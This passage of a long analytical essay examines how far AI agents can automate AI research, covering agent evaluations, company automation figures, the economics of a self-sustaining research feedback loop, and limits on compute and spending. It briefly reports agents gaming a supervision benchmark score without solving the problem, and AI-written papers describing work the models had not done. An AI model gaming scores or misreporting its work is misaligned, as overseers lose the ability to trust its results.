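Newer models exist, and Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, partly because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. But other tests suggest that the problem remains. Inc. Russia describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, worked on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None of the 135 resulting papers met all of the scientists' requirements. An AI judge failed 114 of them on scientific integrity, mostly for describing work that the models had not done. That count is rough, because human scientists agreed with the judge on scientific quality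 only about two-thirds of the time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a test from November 2026 in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models did real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### When a number can settle the answer

AI agents look much stronger when a program can score their results. In one experiment, Anthropic had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with help from a weaker one. The score measures how much of the gap between the two models the training closes, from 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor to 1 if it does as well as it would after learning from correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The agents also found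 ways to raise the score without solving the problem, some of which the researchers had not anticipated.

Another example is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of loss as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) reports that by April 2026 the organisers had credited four recent improvements to AI agents. The work resembles small-scale pretraining research, and people had already spent years making the easy improvements to language-model training. METR cautions elsewhere that such contributions are difficult to compare with human effort, and that people mostly report the successes.

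A measurable score is not always enough for AI agents to match human research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test at Epoch AI in which agents had to find a new training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published in a paper the models had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could measure the performance of anything they tried, and their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the gain from the human method.

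The two results compare AI with different human efforts, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Anthropic's agents competed with two people who spent a week tuning known methods, while Epoch AI's competed with a successful published method, and most human attempts to invent a training method presumably don't produce anything as good. A fairer comparison would give a group of human researchers the same question, budget and time. Even so, the 15% result suggests that current agents struggle to find new ideas that they can't reach by adjusting old ones. Epoch AI's test covered only one method, though, and another might have been easier to rediscover.

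A much larger experiment showed a similar weakness. For 12 weeks, 936 AI agents chose their own hypotheses within broad themes set by people, ran studies on topics such as language-model training, and published the results. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that in blind comparisons with recent human papers, the agents' studies scored higher for experimental rigour and clarity, but lower for novelty and significance. A genuinely new method, concept or problem appeared in 20% of the agents' studies and 89% of the human papers. The agents tended to study small models and slight variations on existing benchmarks. People may have been better at choosing what to study, or the agents may have used small models just because they had fewer chips.

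### What the companies' own measures leave out

AI companies can observe far more research than outsiders can, and their figures look more impressive. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of Claude's share of its AI research work, estimating that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading here means working under human supervision, much like level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Naam points out that, on Anthropic's chart, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of tasks but completes none autonomously.

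The rise from February to August is too large to dismiss, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders can't check them. The index also leaves out how much each piece of work mattered. If Claude led 50 routine analyses in a week and a person made the one decision they all depended on, that week would look highly automated. Claude's share of the work can also grow without people doing any less, if they give it more work because it has become cheap.

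In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy systems. Its goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher.

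An intern in this sense is more than an automated coder, but limiting it to "well-defined" tasks removes much of what makes a directed researcher hard to build. In the shadow evaluation, the agents began to struggle when they had to turn an open question into well-defined tasks and notice that the tasks weren't answering it.

The evidence for the intern is also mixed. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at tasks from researchers, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had required at least one human intervention. In a follow-up, OpenAI reported that from March to October, success without help rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agents improved quickly, but an agent that fails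 at most four-to-eight-hour tasks without help still needs a lot of supervision to finish one that takes several days.

Naam reads the September data more sceptically. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without intervention only 86% of the time. He estimates that over the first seven months of 2026, their success rate was 80% on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and that July was about the same as the average. METR had estimated an 80% time horizon of three hours for Claude Mythos Preview on its own benchmark, twelve times as long. Naam concludes that research at OpenAI is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest.

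Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, and this difference matters. Researchers often give vague instructions and change their minds halfway, so some interventions may be due more to the request than to the agent. Researchers also have no reason to let an agent struggle for an hour when they could step in and finish the job in one minute. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Naam's figure of 15 minutes is therefore a better measure of how long researchers can leave an agent alone and rely on the result than of the most it can do.

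But a directed researcher needs that kind of reliability. An agent that gets each short task right 86% of the time, and never notices a mistake, completes only about 5% of projects made up of 20 such tasks. Agents can catch some of their own errors, so the real figure would be higher, but someone has to catch the rest. The companies' measures and the outside tests are both fairly consistent with agents doing a large and growing amount of research work while people supply the direction and much of the checking.

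### Whether research taste could stall

Research taste is the skill of choosing which questions and experiments to pursue and when to abandon them. AI systems seem to lag furthest behind people in this skill, and it might stall while others improve because reinforcement learning depends on quick, reliable scores. A program can test a piece of code in seconds, but a company could score a decision to spend a month on one research direction rather than another only by finding out how both turn out, and luck would affect the result.

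Human judgments of research are easier to obtain, but they are noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed about whether to accept about a quarter of them. People probably also acquire research taste by seeing which of their own ideas fail, and current models are poor at learning this way. Benjamin Ou and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had models play a complex board game repeatedly, and Epoch AI's newsletter reports little evidence that the models learn from experience.

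AI systems may already recognise bad research better than they can produce good research. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluation correctly identified many of the papers' faults. If their judgements are reliable, a company could use them as scores in reinforcement learning to train agents to do better work. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, but note that both papers deserved rejection, so nobody knows whether the reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones or would have rejected anything.

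The London company Inherent is trying to train research taste directly. It built 310 tasks from 100 scientific papers, removing a chart of results from the paper in each task. Inc. Russia reports that Inherent's agent, Faraday, has to design and run the experiment behind the missing chart, and that training rewards good experimental design as well as a matching result. Faraday beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on Inherent's own test. But somebody had already decided that these experiments were worth doing, so the test measures skill at investigating a question much better than skill at choosing one. A pretraining researcher at OpenAI, quoted in the same report, still believed he had better judgement than AI about which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last long.

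AI might also make up for poor taste by running more experiments. Suppose one in 20 of the experiments that people choose leads to an improvement, compared with one in 200 of those that agents choose. If a company has enough chips for 1,000 experiments a year, people find 50 improvements and agents find five. If the experiments are small enough for agents to run 10,000 on the same chips, agents also find 50. Poor taste is therefore a serious handicap when each experiment takes a lot of computing power, and much less of one when experiments are small and a program can score them. The mix of work at leading AI companies matters more than the result of any single test of taste. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of that work depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-specified scores.

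Even if AI's research taste stalled, progress could continue for a long time. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario in which efficiency keeps improving while people still set the direction, so that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic sees itself on this path. AI would still help improve AI, but only as fast as a limited number of people could make good decisions about what to try.

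In that case, whether a plateau comes first would depend on the threshold. AI already provides useful assistance and can already serve as an automated coder on small projects, so a plateau can no longer come before either. It could still come before a directed researcher that handles open questions. If AI failed to reach that threshold, there might be no visible plateau, because the main measures of progress rely heavily on mathematics and programming and could keep rising.

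A stall in research taste could also end suddenly, because a better training method may be enough to end it, while a chip shortage lasts until new factories and power plants are built. By then the company would already have agents that can write code, run experiments and analyse results, so a single advance could take it from an automated coder to a directed researcher within one generation of models.

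## When AI research speeds up AI enough to sustain itself

A feedback loop may start but be much too weak to keep itself going. Suppose AI agents make a company's researchers 50% more productive, so the company improves its models faster than it could with people alone. If it then stopped hiring and buying chips, progress would slow again unless each improvement in the models sped up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

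*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems alone can keep progress speeding up. Contrary to what Good thought, fully automating research doesn't guarantee this, because improvements may get harder to find faster than the automated researchers get better. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" only for the extreme case in which capabilities go to infinity in a finite time.

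### How strong the loop has to be

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half the training compute to reach the same ability. The growth rate of A is its yearly improvement divided by A. If A and its yearly improvement both rise by 1%, the growth rate stays the same. With outside inputs held fixed, the growth rate therefore rises only if a 1% rise in A raises the yearly improvement by more than 1%.

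A rise in A affects later improvements in two ways. It usually makes the next improvement harder to find, because researchers have already made the easier ones. It also produces more capable models, which do more research. Cunningham and colleagues combine the two effects into a single condition:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

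Each factor is a ratio of percentage changes. For example, the return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that accompanies a 1% rise in research effort when both grow steadily.

They take the first factor to be about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third factor, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 4.5 points when effective compute doubles. The loop then sustains itself if 4.5 more index points are enough to double research effort, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

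There is almost no direct evidence on the second factor, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported in a survey that AI makes them four times as productive. Even if the whole gain came after February 2025, it would be only about 9% per point, and the loop would be about 60% as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself. The fourfold figure is also very likely too high.

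They still think the loop is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points may understate the effect of the latest one. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It probably wouldn't devote so much more compute to agents if they weren't useful, though this doesn't show how much additional research they produced.

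The 15% threshold is uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, as Chan and colleagues assume, and research effort only triples, the threshold falls to about 9% per point, the same as the generous estimate of the loop's present strength. However, research effort has probably grown faster than threefold since companies began running so many agents, which would raise the threshold again. The finding that the loop is still too weak is plausible, but it depends on numbers that nobody outside the companies can measure well.

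### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that makes the two kinds of diminishing returns explicit:

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 when people or agents who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort speeds up research by about 52%. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

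growth rate = c · R^λ / A^β

If β is 0.5 and research effort stays the same, algorithms that are four times as good improve at half the former rate.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, which means that the extra researchers speed up progress by more than the growing difficulty slows it.

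With β = 0.5, each doubling of A takes 0.93 times as long as the one before if λ = 0.6, and 1.07 times as long if λ = 0.4. Progress eventually runs away in the first case and fades in the second, but the two stay fairly close for a long time. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) take three years and nine months in the first case and seven years in the second. With a fixed human staff and no help from AI, each doubling would take 1.41 times as long as the last, and ten would take 37 years. Even a loop that fades can therefore carry progress well past the point where a fixed human staff would have stalled.

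The same equation implies that AI can start speeding up its own development well before that acceleration becomes self-sustaining. Suppose total research effort is the sum of human and AI effort. If AI supplies half the total, a 1% improvement in the algorithms raises total effort by only 0.5%. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, AI has to supply more than 83% of all research effort before progress speeds up unaided, which means raising total effort to more than six times what people provide. A 50% increase would be easy to measure but far below that threshold.

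### When experiments run short of chips

So far, research effort has consisted only of labour, but AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt offers a simple formula for combining the two:

research effort = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour here means how fast the company's staff effectively work. If they worked four times as fast with the same experiment compute, algorithmic progress would be about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes roughly two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so overall AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. The exponents are his guesses, and he considers a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. He intends the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

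Under this formula, if experiment compute is fixed and AI labour grows in proportion to A, research effort grows only as A^0.55. The exponent in the earlier example then falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33. This is below β, so the loop fades, and each doubling takes about 1.13 times as long as the last. Raising the labour exponent from 0.55 to 0.7 gives 0.42, which is still below β.

This may overstate how much work is duplicated. A value of 0.6 for λ makes sense if better algorithms let a company run more copies of an agent, since the copies may repeat each other's work. If the company instead makes each agent think faster, there is less duplication and λ could be close to 1. The combined exponent would then be about 0.55, just above β.

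The main reply to the compute objection is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives the example of algorithms so efficient that a researcher could train a model of GPT-3's size on a laptop. If every experiment needs half the compute when A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Both inputs then grow in proportion to A, and the exponent returns to 0.6. Experiments don't have to improve as much as the algorithms do. In this example, the loop sustains itself if a tenfold improvement in algorithms cuts the compute for a typical experiment by a factor of at least 4.3.

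The reply works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that it fails if a useful experiment has to be about as large as the latest model. Better algorithms let the company train a stronger model with the same training compute, but they increase what it can do with its experiment compute only by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays the same.

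Forethought answers that researchers can often predict the results of large experiments from small ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of the compute. But companies already do this, so it strengthens the loop only if AI gets better at such predictions over time. AI might well do so, and it could also find design faults before an experiment starts or stop one as soon as the answer is clear. But it can only remove so much waste, and once an experiment is well designed, better researchers can't keep reducing the compute it needs in the same way.

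### Can labour replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu used AI companies' choices to study whether more labour can make up for scarce compute. They examined how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute, using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The result is an elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company replaces one input with another when their relative price changes. If it is above 1, the two inputs are good substitutes, and adding AI labour can keep speeding up research without more chips. If it is below 1, the supply of chips limits how fast research can go, however much labour is added. In that case, the loop could sustain itself only if improvements became easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

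The first model estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which suggested that they were very good substitutes. The second model counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute and gave an estimate of −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour is useless without more experiments.

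Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research money on it, as they would if it could replace labour. But the largest models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. If we count these experiments as the input instead of compute, companies spent a growing share on the input whose price was rising fastest, as they would if nothing could replace it.

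The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages, and they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate from Epoch AI, that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest went to experiments. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

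Researchers' own judgements are another source of evidence. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on March 2024 interviews with five people who worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that every employee had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would increase research labour 900-fold. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual pace, and the company would have enough extra compute to run the copies.

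The researchers thought that AI progress might be between 2 and 20 times as fast. Most considered the time and compute needed for experiments the main constraint, and one said that the company already had a backlog of experiments. Small experiments would benefit most, because writing the code is a large part of the effort they take. But some methods work only on large models. Training on human feedback, for example, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2.

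The researchers disagreed about how much better AI could choose and design experiments. One thought that people were already good at this and that noisy results limit how good anyone can get. Another expected a large gain from avoiding experiments that turn out to address the wrong question. They also suggested work that needs little experiment compute, such as writing better instructions for existing models, building many small specialised models, or using the copies' own written work as training data.

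These answers fit the arithmetic above fairly well. With the exponent of 0.33, a 900-fold rise in labour makes research about nine times as fast. Five people's answers to a hypothetical question in 2024 can't settle the exponent, and Forethought's interviewers note that they chose people from their own networks, who probably expected faster progress than most. But even this group thought a 900-fold increase in labour would speed up research by only a small fraction of 900 times.

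### Estimates of the return to software research

The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate than either exponent alone. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research people have put into it, and the loop sustains itself if the ratio is above 1. The worked examples have ratios of 1.2 and 0.8, or about 0.66 with fixed experiment compute.

In an example from Forethought, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers, or a month and a half, and later ones are faster still. Doublings get faster only if each needs less than twice as much work as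 the last.

To estimate the ratio from history, researchers compare how fast software became more efficient with how fast the research workforce grew. In image recognition, for example, efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Forethought lists these central estimates, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
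| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The estimate for image recognition has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate in the last row is very rough. It is a typical improvement of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer-science graduates.

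Forethought estimates that the present ratio for AI is between about 1 and 4, partly because these figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after pretraining. It lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which the stock of chips is fixed, because the historical gains came while compute was growing quickly. That growth let researchers run more experiments every year and make the easy improvements at each new scale. This large correction moves the range from almost entirely above 1 to both sides of it.

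Even a ratio below 1 could bring a burst of rapid progress. Forethought considers a case with a ratio of 0.7, in which software is doubling every month when AI takes over all the research. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. Forethought compares this very roughly to the current yearly gain from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

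*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds the condition that AI must both become more efficient at the tasks it can already do and take on new tasks, each fast enough for the loop to sustain itself. The paper divides research into many tasks that all have to get done, rather than treating research effort as a single quantity, which would imply that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that humans still do limit overall progress. If it only takes on more tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more work.

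The paper estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability, both of which have to be above 1 for the speedup to sustain itself. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. It relies mainly on comparing how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score on a science test has fallen with how quickly the companies' staff has grown. The estimate for capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. It uses METR's time horizons and assumes that research consists of tasks of different lengths, and that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Under that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

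In a simulation with 200,000 random draws from the plausible range of each input, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. According to the paper, this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too noisy and come from past AI development. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws, but I would not rely much on that ranking. In METR's results, models fail some short tasks and complete some long ones, and the work that is hardest to automate, such as choosing a research direction, may not resemble a long software task. The paper also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so the 49% figure describes a favourable case.

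### Losses around the loop

Naam estimated in September 2026 that the feedback loop between AI and AI research would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation implies that it needs to be about 1.7 times stronger.

A lower estimate of how much AI helps researchers would account for a gap of that size. Greenblatt's best guess in April was that AI helped Anthropic as much as having its technical staff work 1.55 times as fast would. Using 1.55 instead of 4 in the calculation gives about 2.7% more effort per index point, and the loop would need to be 5.6 times stronger to sustain itself. If labour also has an exponent of only 0.55 within research effort, that factor rises to about ten. Naam's range is therefore reasonable if the present uplift is modest and stays modest. But he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly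 underestimated AI progress, and the factor could shrink quickly if newer models help much more than older ones did.

The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert argues that gains are lost at each step of the loop. A better model has to produce better research, the research has to yield better algorithms, and the algorithms have to make the next model more capable. If each step passed on 80% of the gain, about half would remain after one round and about a quarter after two.

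There is good reason to expect such losses, because AI helps more with some parts of model training than with others. Amdahl's law applies here too. If a training method consists of two processes that each use half the compute, improving only one can at most double the method's efficiency. Some processes are also close to a natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, so it can improve by at most a factor of two. They expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while, then slows when it reaches a part of the work where AI helps less.

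One reply to Lambert is that not every step has to lose something. A company can give all its agents a better model at once, so one discovery improves the whole automated workforce. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, the product of the steps has to exceed 1, so a strong step can make up for a weak one. The losses may also shrink as AI gets better at the parts of research that now hold it back.

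Another reply is that a loop with losses can still matter a lot. If each gain leads to another half as large, the total is twice the original gain. If each leads to another 90% as large, the total is ten times the original. In general, a loop that returns a fraction f of each gain multiplies progress from outside inputs by 1/(1 − f) in the long run, as long as f stays below 1. At the strength that Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the factor would be about 2.3. At the lower strengths in Naam's range, it would be between 1.1 and 1.25.

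A loop of this kind speeds up progress as long as companies keep adding people, chips and money, but it fades if they stop. Lambert's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt runaway progress, but a weaker reason to expect a plateau while companies are still expanding.

Each trip around the loop also takes time. Ord shows that growth can't approach infinity in finite time unless the time per loop quickly approaches zero. Large pretraining runs now take months. Forethought replies that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, the company could finish the next run in a third of the time and still use ten times the effective compute. But this would leave less of the gain for making the model more capable.

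### Which diminishing returns matter before and after the threshold

Until AI does a substantial share of the research, progress in algorithms depends mainly on how fast human research effort grows. When effort grows steadily, A in the research equation grows λ/β times as fast. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a company whose research effort grows 2.3-fold a year (about as fast as OpenAI's staff has grown recently) improves its algorithms about 2.7-fold a year. If effort stopped growing, the next doubling of A would take 10 months, and the three after that would take 14, 20 and 28 months. Growing difficulty alone could therefore cause a plateau before the research threshold, but only if companies stopped expanding their research or expanded it much more slowly.

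Diminishing returns to training compute and data also matter at this stage, because they affect how soon models become good enough to do research. They still matter afterwards, because the loop depends on better algorithms producing more capable models, and algorithms may contribute less if companies stop adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to the level that the available training compute can exploit, and further improvements are useless until the company gets more compute. The historical evidence is hard to interpret, though, because researchers may have found methods suited to large scales simply because companies kept paying for larger training runs.

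The relative weight of labour and experiment compute in research matters much less before the threshold than after it. Staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. When two inputs grow at nearly the same rate, research effort grows at about that rate too, whether labour's exponent is 0.3 or 0.7. After the threshold, a company could increase AI labour a hundredfold while its chips for experiments only triple. Research effort would then rise 35-fold with a labour exponent of 0.7, but only about ninefold with 0.3. Because labour and compute have grown at similar rates so far, past data are little help in estimating the exponent, even though the strength of the loop depends on it.

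Duplicated work also becomes more important. A company that hires 50 more researchers can give them different projects, but a hundred thousand copies of one model may have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. The past value of λ comes from human teams, so it could be too high for AI.

A plateau before the threshold could also make the loop weaker or stronger when it eventually starts. Forethought expects the return to software research to fall as software approaches its physical limits, so the return is more likely to still be above 1 if AI can do the research sooner. During a long delay, people would use up some of the easier improvements before the automated researchers arrived. But companies might also accumulate chips, which would give the automated researchers more compute for experiments. A late start would probably weaken the loop if ideas are the scarcer input and strengthen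 it if chips are.

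## When growth in compute, data and money could slow

People who expect AI progress to level off before AI can do useful research mostly rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Recent gains in capability came mostly from inputs that were growing very fast.
2. That growth has to slow at some point between about 2027 and 2031.
3. Slower growth in inputs means much slower gains in capability.
4. The research threshold lies beyond what AI systems will have reached by then.

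*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argues that progress could slow after 2030. Companies might reach artificial general intelligence before then, during the current rush to buy chips. But continuing the rush beyond 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, so if they haven't succeeded by then, they face many years of small gains in the efficiency of models and chips.

*Slowdown After 2028*, by the commentator Vladimir Nesov, estimates how long spending on AI training systems can keep growing at its recent pace. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. Nesov estimates that a leading training system in 2026 has about 160 times as much computing power, an increase of 3.55-fold a year. Compute per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold a year, and the rest of the increase comes from higher spending. A leading training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and $22–28 billion in 2026.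 At that pace, one would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov finds borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has had a transformative commercial success by then.

If spending levels off, compute grows only as fast as it gets cheaper, doubling about every two years instead of every six or seven months. Nesov calculates that training compute could grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

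### How much growing inputs contributed

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, treats compute as the main driver of AI progress. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. But by the estimates Chan and colleagues use, software has improved slightly faster than compute has grown, and Greenblatt attributes roughly two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms. If training compute is the only input counted, growth in inputs probably did not produce most of the gains.

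The claim is much more plausible if inputs include research staff and experiment compute. Both have grown two- to threefold a year or faster, and both helped produce better algorithms. Epoch AI also argues that the most important algorithmic advances were general methods for using more compute. Reasoning models are an example. Many researchers had predicted that models would need a better way to use compute when answering, but reinforcement learning for this purpose only worked once base models were large enough.

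The case for an early plateau therefore depends on algorithmic progress slowing along with growth in compute. That growth would also have to slow soon, which could happen for several reasons.

### Whether spending can keep growing

Extra spending accounts for about 70% of the growth in Nesov's figures, and companies have so far kept increasing their spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion, and their third-quarter spending was 84% higher than a year earlier. Bank of America expects the largest data-centre companies to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026). Three more years of growth at that pace would bring the total to nearly $5 trillion in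 2030.

The investment has to bring in revenue because these companies are running out of spare cash. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together had $36 billion left over after investment in the third quarter of 2025, and were $45 billion short a year later. They can borrow the difference or sell shares, but only as long as lenders and shareholders expect AI to earn the money back. If the equipment lasts five years, the purchases of 2026 alone have to bring in about $146 billion a year to cover their purchase price, plus enough for electricity, wages and any profit.

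Investors have started to doubt Big Tech's spending on AI. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of its market value in one day in October, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Its advertising business, which had helped pay for the data centres, was growing at its slowest pace in five quarters, and the AI features in its search engine were making search less profitable. But demand for AI computing is strong. Sales of Microsoft's cloud service rose 48% in a year, and Google's cloud sales more than doubled.

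None of the four companies cut its plans much in response. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered computing capacity late. An investor-led slowdown is possible in 2027, though there is no sign of one in the companies' plans yet. Around 2030, a slowdown of this kind becomes hard to avoid unless AI revenue grows enormously. Epoch AI notes that the revenue of the leading AI developers has been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030.

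A plateau in capabilities could also slow spending. If new models stopped getting much better, companies might put their money into serving existing models cheaply instead of training larger ones, which would slow progress further.

### Larger projects take longer

Even with enough money, a company has to wait for its chips and buildings. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model.

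| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

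Long lead times slow growth if investors want to see the returns from one project before they pay for a much larger one. If each project is ten times the size of the last, compute grows 2.2-fold a year when investors wait three years for results, and 1.6-fold when they wait five. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. A simple extrapolation gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with longer lead times, Epoch AI expects one around 2035. It says the effect of lead times might be half as large.

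The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that investors wait, which they mostly haven't done in 2026. SpaceX, for example, plans to spend $278 billion on data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua, after budgeting $88 billion for all its investments in 2026. Companies can also build faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. But a company that orders early still has to wait for a chip factory, and Microsoft's late deliveries suggest that supply is already limited in places.

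### Longer training runs, power and chips

Companies have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to longer runs. This trend can't last long, because a company that starts a two-year run today risks losing to a rival that starts a year later with better algorithms and faster chips.

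Epoch AI assumes that training runs won't last much longer than a year. It found that the training compute of 42 leading models has grown 4.8-fold a year. It also estimated how much compute 19 of those models could have used if their hardware had run for a year, and that amount has grown 3.2-fold a year. If both trends continue, training compute will reach the one-year amount in March 2029, with a 90% range from February 2028 to November 2030. After that, training compute could keep growing 4.8-fold a year only if companies added hardware faster.

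The limit on the length of training runs could take effect earlier or later. In one earlier Epoch AI scenario, even six months was too long for a run, while a limit of three years would move the date to 2031. *AI in 2030* cites recent reports that the leading companies' runs had already settled at around two months. If those reports are right, growth from longer runs may already have ended, several years before the central estimate.

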